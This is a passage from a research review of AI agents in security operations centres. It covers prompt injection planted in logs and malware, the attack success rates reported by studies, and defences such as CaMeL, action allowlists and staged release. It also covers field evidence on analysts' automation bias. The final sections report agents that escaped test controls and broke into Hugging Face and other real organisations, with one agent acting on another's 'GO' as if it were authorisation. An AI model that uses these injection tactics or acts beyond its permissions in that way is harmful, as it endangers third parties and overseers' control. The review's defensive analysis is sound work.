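The overlap in the attacks that the five standard approaches missed is better evidence. In 26 cases, all five missed the same attack. They missed 53.5% of attacks on average, so if their errors had been independent, this would have happened about ten times at most. The approaches used the same model and search tools, and differed only in how they organised the work. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had errors in common.

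Using different models may not be enough to solve this. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with Qwen3.5, a small model from Alibaba, on the set of 300 alerts. It missed four attacks, as GPT-4.1 had, and the two versions disagreed on only two alerts, so at least three of the four missed attacks were the same. Gemma4, a Google model, caught all 54 attacks but raised 31 false alarms, compared with one each for the other two.

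*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) combined the three best language models it tested and reached 82.8% accuracy, with a 12% false alarm rate. In the SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, that rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day.

Some shared errors come from the evidence. In the main ALERT-BENCH test, three of AIDA's seven misses had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. In the second set of logs, the investigator searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once, and found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge saw the same result and agreed to close the case. Vinay warns that an error can spread quickly through a system once a second agent has approved it. A second checker is probably more useful if it makes its own searches or reads a different source, such as a record of the commands run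 on the computer.

How a SOC should combine several verdicts depends on which error it most wants to avoid. If it escalated an alert whenever any of the five standard approaches did, it would miss 11.6% of attacks instead of 40.4%, but it would send analysts 14% of all harmless alerts. For containment, it could require all five to escalate. In the test, they did so for 32 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. By the zero-failure rule, this result supports a false alarm rate below about 0.3%. At that rate, a SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day could still take nearly 30 wrong containment actions daily.

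## Experiments in which an attacker writes the input

The attackers in ALERT-BENCH did nothing to mislead the model that read about them. A real intruder could try, because much of what a security agent reads is text the intruder chose. For example, a sign-in log records whatever someone types as a username, even if it isn't a name. An intruder can also choose the text in web addresses, emails, file names and the strings inside a program.

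Attackers can easily get text into a log. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attacking a website is enough, since the defender logs each request anyway. Shah (2026) writes in *LogJack* that any user whose input causes an error can usually do the same, because error messages tend to include the input. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes how a phishing page can also contain text that a model reads but victims can't see. An opponent chooses the wording in these attacks, whereas the kind of rewording that caused problems for many agents in the Princeton tests happens by accident.

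### How a log entry can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts text into material that a model will read, so that the model serves the outsider instead of its user. In this schematic log, the square brackets stand for what somebody typed into a sign-in form:

```
02:14  sign-in failed  username: j.smith
02:15  sign-in failed  username: [a sentence saying that no action is needed]
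```

A program that counts failed sign-ins treats the two lines alike. A language model receives the SOC's instructions and the log as one stream of tokens, so it may take the sentence as an instruction and close the alert.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text from a form as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

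Some injected text gives a false, innocent explanation for suspicious activity, such as a claim that an engineer is doing approved repairs. Telling the model to treat the log as data does little against such text, because it contains no instructions and the false claim is part of the data.

### Why an average failure rate misleads

Suppose an agent wrongly closes 1% of attack alerts. If an attacker can keep changing the text, and each version has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 299 versions works. Under the zero-failure rule, a defender needs the same number of tests, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Once a version works, the attacker can reuse it, and the agent may miss nearly all of those attacks. Deterministic inference makes such a failure easier to repeat.

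The attacker has to find out which version worked. On a live network, each failed attempt may raise an alarm, which is why David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. But an attacker who knows which model a SOC uses can rent the same one and test attempts on it in private.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a persistent attacker in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model wrote text for the fields an intruder would control, received a verdict from the triage model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and tried again. The triage model wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases before the attacker added any text. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. If every attempt on every case had an independent 22% chance of success, 86% would have been closed within eight, so some cases were evidently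 much harder to hide than others.

The more capable Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases unaided. It closed 17% of the rest after one attempt and no more after three further attempts. Calls to the two models cost between $0.0008 and $0.009 each, so 3,000 practice attempts would cost less than $30.

### Tests on triage, malware analysis and repair

Pandey and Bhujang injected text into synthetic attack logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested four kinds of injection on three tasks at four levels of defence, with 120 attack logs for each combination. Injections that simply told the model to ignore its instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time without defences and 15% when the prompt marked each log field as untrusted.

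Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a finished verdict made the model leave out or play down the attack in 96% of undefended cases. None of these summaries explicitly called the attack benign, so a monitor searching for the word "benign" would have missed them all.

The strongest defence limited the model to a few fixed answers. It cut attackers' average success rate across all injections and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes kinds of injection that almost never worked, which no sensible attacker would choose. An attacker who picked the best kind for each task would have succeeded 30% of the time on average against the same defence.

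Cover stories also misled a model analysing malware. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious. They added text presenting each program as part of a genuine security product, without changing its behaviour. Gemini then called 30 of the 35 benign, although direct orders had changed none of its verdicts to benign.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the altered programs benign, but they gave 71% and 43% of them, respectively, a verdict milder than "malicious". The attack may not have caused all of these milder verdicts, because the team selected the programs by Gemini's original verdicts and the other two models may have rated some of them lower from the start. In a separate run, a prompt telling Gemini to distrust a program's claims about itself reduced its benign verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15.

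Shah tested agents that could run commands to repair cloud systems, though his software intercepted every command before it took effect. He tested each of eight models on 32 injected texts, five times per text. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt asked only for a report and forbade repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's was below 2%.

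Claude Sonnet had no failures in 160 trials, but the trials used only 32 different texts, so we can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 9%, even for attacks like these. The model also issued dangerous commands of its own in 19% of trials, despite noticing the injection in most of them. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so it was unfit for this job even without an attacker.

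### Attacks adapted to the defence

All the injections in the last three studies were fixed in advance, apart from some choice of wording by the researchers. A defence can do well on a fixed set because its designers have seen similar examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some meant to stop injection and others meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero against most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

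One of the 12 defenses was a model trained to resist injection. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Three of the four separate detectors, which screen text before the model reads it, let through more than 90% of adapted attacks. These attackers had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores, so their task was easier than most intruders' would be.

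Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) used 100 invented tasks in which the attacker tries to make an agent call an unrelated tool. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and could make a total of 320 attempts per task. The table gives the share of tasks on which each Gemini model resisted every attempt.

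| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A test with only the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The strongest attacker broke 13 tasks in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in the next 170, with no sign of levelling off. Three leading downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood 150 attempts on 5% of tasks or fewer. Their weakness matters to a SOC that runs its own model to get deterministic inference or keep its logs private.

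The test probably overstates the danger in some respects. Google switched off the safeguards that normally surround its models, the attackers received a score after every attempt, and the unrelated tool calls were harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse them.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Some defences assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and limit the damage. One way to do this is to have a system outside the model keep instructions separate from data. In CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a model writes a program for the task before seeing the results its tools return, so text in those results can't add new steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, found that the extended version was reasonably useful only after the researchers had documented the format of every tool's output, which they consider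 a modest, one-time effort.

CaMeL would probably reduce performance more in a SOC, because an investigator chooses each search after seeing the last result, while a program written in advance can follow only the paths its author foresaw. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the verdict is correct, because a model still has to judge evidence that may include a false explanation planted by the attacker.

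A narrower kind of separation is to clean the data first. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which planted system data misled IT-operations agents 90% of the time on average. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning such data using its known structure blocked such attacks without hurting normal performance. This should work best on fields with a strict format, such as dates and addresses, and less well on emails or command lines, where free text is part of the evidence.

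Another approach is to take away tools once an agent has read outside text. David C relays a rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. If the rule were applied strictly, an agent that had read a log line containing an intruder's text couldn't contain the intruder. Shah proposes a looser version in which the agent can read freely but needs human approval to change anything, and can't change access rights or run shell commands at all. The SOC then loses the speed of automatic containment.

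Ordinary code can also check each action before it happens. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, tested this on agents that examine unknown programs. Text planted in the programs led two models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the text purely as data reduced this to 15. A check outside the models then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests, although 40 requests are too few to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 7%.

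*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Code checks the details of the chosen action and builds the command. An attacker therefore can't make the agent run an arbitrary command, but may still persuade it to block a valid address that shouldn't be blocked, such as that of the company's own mail server.

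The team also put a filter in front of the model, which raised the share of injections caught from 25% to 94.5% and blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, one machine handling one alert at a time could process about 6,000 alerts a day. The test used a fixed set of injections, so the 94.5% is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

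Besides taking time, filters can make an agent complete fewer tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector cut the share of tasks a GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 61% to 32%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised that share to 70%, but Nasr and colleagues broke this defence more than 95% of the time.

In triage, closing an alert is the action that most needs a check. In Canale's complete system, alerts above a set risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. The system detected 127 of 209 simulated attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. With Gemini 4 as the model, the remaining 25 also reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The confidence rule added 2.5 false alarms a day, but without it four attacks would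 not have reached analysts.

An adaptive attacker targeted seven of the attacks and hid none. Twice it got an alert closed, but each time the same attack had set off another alert that it couldn't influence. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 hid four attacks without any injection. The policy can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types for which Canale had not tuned the detection rules.

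### Can training remove the problem?

The case for training is that models have improved quickly and training methods are improving too. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave almost no protection, but they note that image-recognition models became more robust when researchers generated new attacks throughout training. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a similar method, training an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

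David C thinks it's very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. He advises designers to limit the consequences of an attack with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and to consider not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Kurakin and colleagues, whose company trains the most resistant model in their test, also conclude that defences shouldn't rely only on hardening the model.

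David C's argument explains why training can't offer a guarantee, but not how low the failure rate can go. That depends partly on whether defenders' models improve faster than attackers'. Gemini 4 Argon's results favour containment for now. Weaker models seldom misled it within 150 attempts, but a copy of itself did so on 13% of tasks, and a SOC can't choose which model its attackers use.

A model that never followed instructions in a log could still be misled by a cover story. Human analysts can be too, although an attacker can't test a story thousands of times on a copy of an analyst. The remedy is to check the story against evidence the attacker can't fake. A SOC can check a claim of approved repairs against its own maintenance records, and a program's claimed maker against its digital signature. Choi and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to check signatures and similar claims,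 then telling the model which ones passed.

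## Field studies and surveys of security teams

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the alerts and attacks they gave to agents. Studies of working security teams are less controlled, but they show which jobs analysts give to a model and what they do with its answers.

### Resolution times at Microsoft's customers

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examines Security Copilot, an assistant that the researchers' employer, Microsoft, sells to security teams. The study compares 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 that had not, using records of 95,522 incidents. Because the two groups may already have worked at different speeds, it compares how much each group's speed changed. For example, if adopters went from 10 hours per incident to 6 while the others went from 12 to 11, the estimated saving from Copilot would be three hours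 per incident, the adopters' four-hour reduction minus the others' one-hour reduction.

In the third month after adoption, the adopters' mean time to resolve an incident was 30% lower than the comparison group's trend would predict. The first two months showed no statistically significant difference. A delayed effect is plausible because teams may need time to learn a new tool, but the third month's p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If Copilot had no effect and the three monthly tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time.

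A bigger problem is that companies chose for themselves whether to adopt Copilot. The method removes differences that stay constant, such as company size, but not changes that coincide with adopting Copilot. A company that buys Copilot in the same quarter that it hires ten analysts will get faster whether or not Copilot helps. The three researchers acknowledge that such hidden factors prevent them from claiming cause and effect.

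They also measured speed rather than correctness, so a team that quickly dismissed real attacks would score well. A follow-up by Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI in Live Operations*, came a little closer to measuring correctness by linking adoption to a lower probability that a team would reopen an incident. But teams reopen only the incidents they learn they got wrong. The study also linked adoption to fewer alerts per incident. It reports only an association, whereas Microsoft tells customers in its marketing that Copilot "reduces" alerts per incident by 23%.

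### 108 tickets at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines a single SOC in much more detail. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a large university for 14 months and built an agent around the routine they had learned. The agent searches logs, looks up addresses in reputation services and drafts a report, but it can't change any system or close a ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 live tickets they chose themselves between late April and the end of July 2026.

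The SOC's analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The agent reported its lookups as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating them by hand because a model can invent a result. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source's page, which the model could not have made up. Use rose after that, and the agent handled 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the records. A screenshot proves what a search returned, but not that it was the right search, and poor searches caused many of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

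The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. Most of the disagreement came from the 40 tickets the agent had called uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a tunnelling service that students often use for their own projects. Any analyst there knew this, but the agent could not have found it out with its tools.

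The analysts chose a milder verdict on 8 of the 30 tickets that the agent called malicious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, or analysts may seldom look for reasons to doubt that an alert is harmless once they have read a tidy report explaining why it is. Banstola and colleagues had no one independently check the verdicts, and they state clearly that their data describe the agent's use rather than its accuracy.

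The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but that estimate relies on the analysts' memories of how long the work took by hand. One of them had put the manual work at 8 minutes if a ticket was routine and at 20 to 30 if it was complex, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent. That median includes interruptions, so the analyst may or may not have saved time.

The analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, and they ran about half of the tickets under their own versions. They kept more of the text on those tickets. Because so many versions were in use, even perfect checking of the 108 tickets would not have measured the miss rate of any one version.

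### What practitioners say they use

Other evidence suggests that most analysts have used models for smaller jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, were requests to explain, analyse or write commands, and 22% were requests to write or edit text. One-offs made up 41% of the conversations.

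To cover a wider range of workplaces, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 892 relevant posts from three cybersecurity forums on Reddit for *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*. The posts were written between December 2022 and September 2025, and the researchers coded each one for the tools, uses and opinions it mentioned. Triage and incident response came up most often, in 139 of the 325 posts about uses. But among posts describing tools already in use, 28% were about scripts and search queries, 26% about reports and only 18% about triage and response.

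Security teams mostly used models as decision support. Some let a model make a first assessment for an analyst to approve, and a few let it resolve low-stakes alerts. Only five posts described handing whole classes of work to a model with minimal human involvement. In one, a self-described security chief had a system that isolated computers and disabled accounts by itself.

The posters liked what the tools could do and how fast they did it, but almost nobody praised their reliability.

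| Subject of the opinion | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Nath and colleagues conclude that unreliability sets the limit on how autonomously models can work, because somebody has to check each answer before using it. Checking can take more effort than the model saves. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its model as dealing with incidents, although another's had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two.

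Forum posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers could not verify who the posters were or where they worked, and they suspect that Reddit attracts people with an unusual interest in new technology. They also counted posts rather than organisations. The share of adoption posts that reported active use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the year after, but the first figure is based on only 26 posts. People can only complain about errors they notice, so they are more likely to post about malware that a model invented than about a real attack they missed because a model closed the alert.

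For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews show how people reason about delegation, but not how common a practice is, because all the participants had used language models and many came through the researchers' own contacts. In almost all the interviews, relying too much on the model ranked as the most serious risk, mainly because it could let an attack through. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the model's output. One manager expected people to skip one review, then another, until the model was making decisions that nobody had agreed to give it.

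Many still felt they had little choice but to adopt language models because of competition. Their safeguards were less advanced than their plans. Almost all mentioned reducing errors by giving a model relevant records from the organisation's own files, but only one reported doing so. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response, including triage of alerts about one account signing in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

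### Surveys that vendors pay for

Vendors' figures suggest much faster delegation. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a 2026 survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents for investigating alerts. In the survey, 39% of respondents had AI in full production, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Respondents also said that 55% of alerts are never investigated, the problem Dropzone's product is meant to solve.

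ITPro's article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. The wording might explain why only 23% of respondents said they were keen to have AI that investigates end to end on its own, when 39% said they already used it for autonomous investigations. Respondents may have been allowed to choose only one wish from a list, or many may have understood "autonomous" loosely. Even a fully autonomous investigation need not lead to autonomous action. Dropzone's vice-president told ITPro that the company's agents only collect evidence and have no permission to change anything.

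Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece from another vendor, Exaforce, describes customers going further. Most start with an agent that recommends actions for approval, then let it act within set limits on common kinds of alert once it has a record of accurate conclusions. This order is sensible. But the article reports a 95% cut in one customer's investigation time and no error rates, so readers can't tell how accurate the agents' conclusions were.

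### A good record can hide a high miss rate

Undiscovered misses can make such a record badly misleading. Suppose that an agent misses a share $m$ of real attacks and that the SOC later discovers a share $d$ of those misses. The miss rate in its records will be

$$\frac{md}{1 - m + md}.$$

If an agent misses 20 of 100 attacks and the security operations center (SOC) later discovers two of those misses, the SOC's records will show 80 attacks caught and two missed. The recorded miss rate is then 2.4%, while the true rate is 20%. A SOC that discovered ten of the misses would record 11%, so the same agent would appear less reliable at the SOC that found more of its misses.

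One of the Reddit posters said an agent had reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day, and had found things the poster would have overlooked. Both claims may be true, but the poster had no way to know whether the agent had missed other relevant alerts.

### When analysts see the verdict first

The obvious remedy is to have analysts review the agent's verdicts, and an experiment at Microsoft shows how much a verdict can influence that review. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and they earned more for speed and accuracy. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent, while a control group of 52 worked without them.

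The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue falsely showed the agent calling one malicious email harmless, with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email, and one harmless email malicious.

Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. The false "malicious" verdicts made little difference, with 54% of analysts misjudging those emails when they saw the verdict and 48% when they did not. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, therefore appeared only with the false "not malicious" verdict, where it does the most damage.

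The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. The control group saw them in random order, but the other group first saw all the emails the agent had called malicious, and people may become less careful once they think they have seen the most dangerous ones. Deferring to the agent was fairly reasonable, since the analysts had been told that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Deferring also made them better at recognising harmless emails, which they judged correctly 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the control group.

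Bono concludes that security teams have little reason to show analysts the emails that the agent considers harmless. When he tested the product, before its general release, it already closed those emails without review. Doing so accounted for 83% of the product's largest reported benefit, a 6.5-fold increase in the number of malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time.

The paper's own figures make it harder to decide whether analysts should check the emails the agent closes. According to the paper, Microsoft's internal measurements suggest that the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right. About 12% of the reported emails in the paper's sample were malicious. Out of 1,000 reports, the agent would therefore close about 880, including 24 attacks. If analysts read all 880 and behaved as they did in the trial, they would catch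 13 of the 24 attacks and wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. Whether catching 13 phishing emails is worth that work depends on how much harm one of them can do.

The agent missed 20% of malicious emails, and analysts in the control group, who worked without it, missed 21%. When agent and analysts worked in sequence, an attack was caught only if the agent flagged it and an analyst then confirmed it. Analysts confirmed 88% of correctly flagged attacks, so together they caught about 70% of all attacks. Bono found no statistically significant difference between this rate and the control group's 79% after allowing for experience, although a difference of a few points could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

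A team that closes phishing reports this way can measure how many attacks it misses by checking a random sample of the closed emails. A sample of 110 would contain about three attacks on average. The analysts who read the sample should not see the agent's verdict, because if they do, they will overlook nearly half of its mistakes. This check would not work where attacks are as rare as in the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day.

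### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on who is doing the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real jobs. Bono's analysts were experts doing a realistic task and the effect was still large, though they were not protecting their own company.

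Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower (95% interval roughly 20% to 80%). The task did not involve computer networks, and doing better than the public doesn't mean a military analyst will catch enough errors.

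In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In a SOC, an analyst can agree that an alert is harmless with one click but has to start an investigation to disagree. One analyst at the university told the researchers near the end of their study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

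### Where delegation has outrun the evidence

Security teams have quickly adopted language models for advice despite little evidence that the advice is accurate, but most of it is easy to check. For example, an analyst who asks for a search query can run it to see whether it works. A draft verdict is riskier because reading it affects the judgment the analyst needs to catch its errors.

Few security teams still seem to let an agent contain attacks on its own. The examples come from a handful of Reddit posts and vendors' accounts of their customers, and even Dropzone doesn't let its agents do this. None of these sources gives a rate of wrong actions, so the teams that allow it began without published field evidence that it was safe.

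Security teams have gone furthest beyond measured reliability in letting agents close alerts. Delegating this task saves the most time and doesn't require giving the agent dangerous permissions. For phishing reports, the vendor's own rough measurement puts the miss rate at about 20%, and the human baseline is no better. The studies of live SOCs described here give no independently checked miss rate for any other kind of alert.

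## Case reports of failures, overreach and lost service

Few measured error rates are available from live SOCs, so reports on individual incidents provide some of the missing evidence. They can reveal kinds of failure that averages hide, though a single case can't show how often something goes wrong. One of the clearest examples didn't involve a language model.

### One faulty update, 8.5 million computers

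CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out new detection patterns that crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew them 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update still affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services.

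CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small mismatch. The new type of pattern could check 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st, and the automated tests missed it for the same reason. One of the July patterns required a specific value, so the software tried to check the 21st, read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

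CrowdStrike had released four earlier patterns of this type without trouble, and it cites those successes as one reason it released the July ones. Under the zero-failure rule, four clean releases support only the claim that fewer than 53% of releases fail. The July release differed from the first four, so even that limit does not apply to it.

An error rate per change also leaves out how many machines each change affects. Suppose an agent makes one wrong change in a thousand. If it works on one laptop at a time, the mistake disables one laptop, but if it edits a policy that every laptop follows, the same mistake can stop the whole company.

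CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent new detection patterns to all customers at once because they were data rather than code. A SOC could easily treat an agent the same way, testing a new model for weeks but adding a sentence to the agent's instructions at every site on the same afternoon.

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has sent new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. It waits at each stage to check for crashes or a jump in false alarms, and customers can decide when and where they receive the patterns. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a similar requirement for security companies in Microsoft's partner programme, which must release updates gradually and monitor the effects. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*,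 Microsoft's David Weston warns that companies that can't meet the requirements can't be partners. Microsoft is also helping security companies move their products out of the most privileged part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

Staged release works well against crashes because they appear quickly. It is much less effective at catching an agent that has started to miss attacks. Suppose a SOC with 10 attacks a day gives a new version of its agent 1% of the alerts, and the new version misses 10% of attacks. The new version will handle about one attack every ten days and miss about one every hundred days, and the SOC may never discover the miss. Staging also delays protection against new threats, which is why CrowdStrike had a fast route for detection patterns.

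### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, whereas CrowdStrike's software had done what it was programmed to do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

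OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around the controls, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so the agents ran without the cyber filters, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that its products have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A SOC would also need to know the actual rates, because a hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. OpenAI also believes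 that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. A SOC will also sometimes give its agent an impossible task, such as investigating an alert whose logs have expired. A persistent agent may then look for the answer in systems it has no permission to open.

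The agents also took instructions from one another. One paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, so an average would make the group look more cautious than it was. In a SOC where several agents work together, one agent approving another's request could undo the restraint of the rest.

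Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to agents in a cyber test that were using an improvised message board, but they treated the alert much as an analyst treats a benign trigger and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In late May, another team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise the board's significance.

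OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Pan and colleagues use such incidents to show how several levels of a system can fail together. An agent finds a way out of its test environment, its own checks don't stop it, it acts on real systems without permission, and the people running the test oversee it poorly. A triage agent with narrow permissions and normal safeguards is much less likely to fail this way, partly because nobody has told it to break into systems. The incidents are a closer match for agents that test a company's own defences, and the closest match for military units that attack other networks.

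### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

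| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop on that basis |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package it had published, one of them at a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
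| Internal research model (one run) | One company, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions, because the models faced different tasks and two appear in only one run each.

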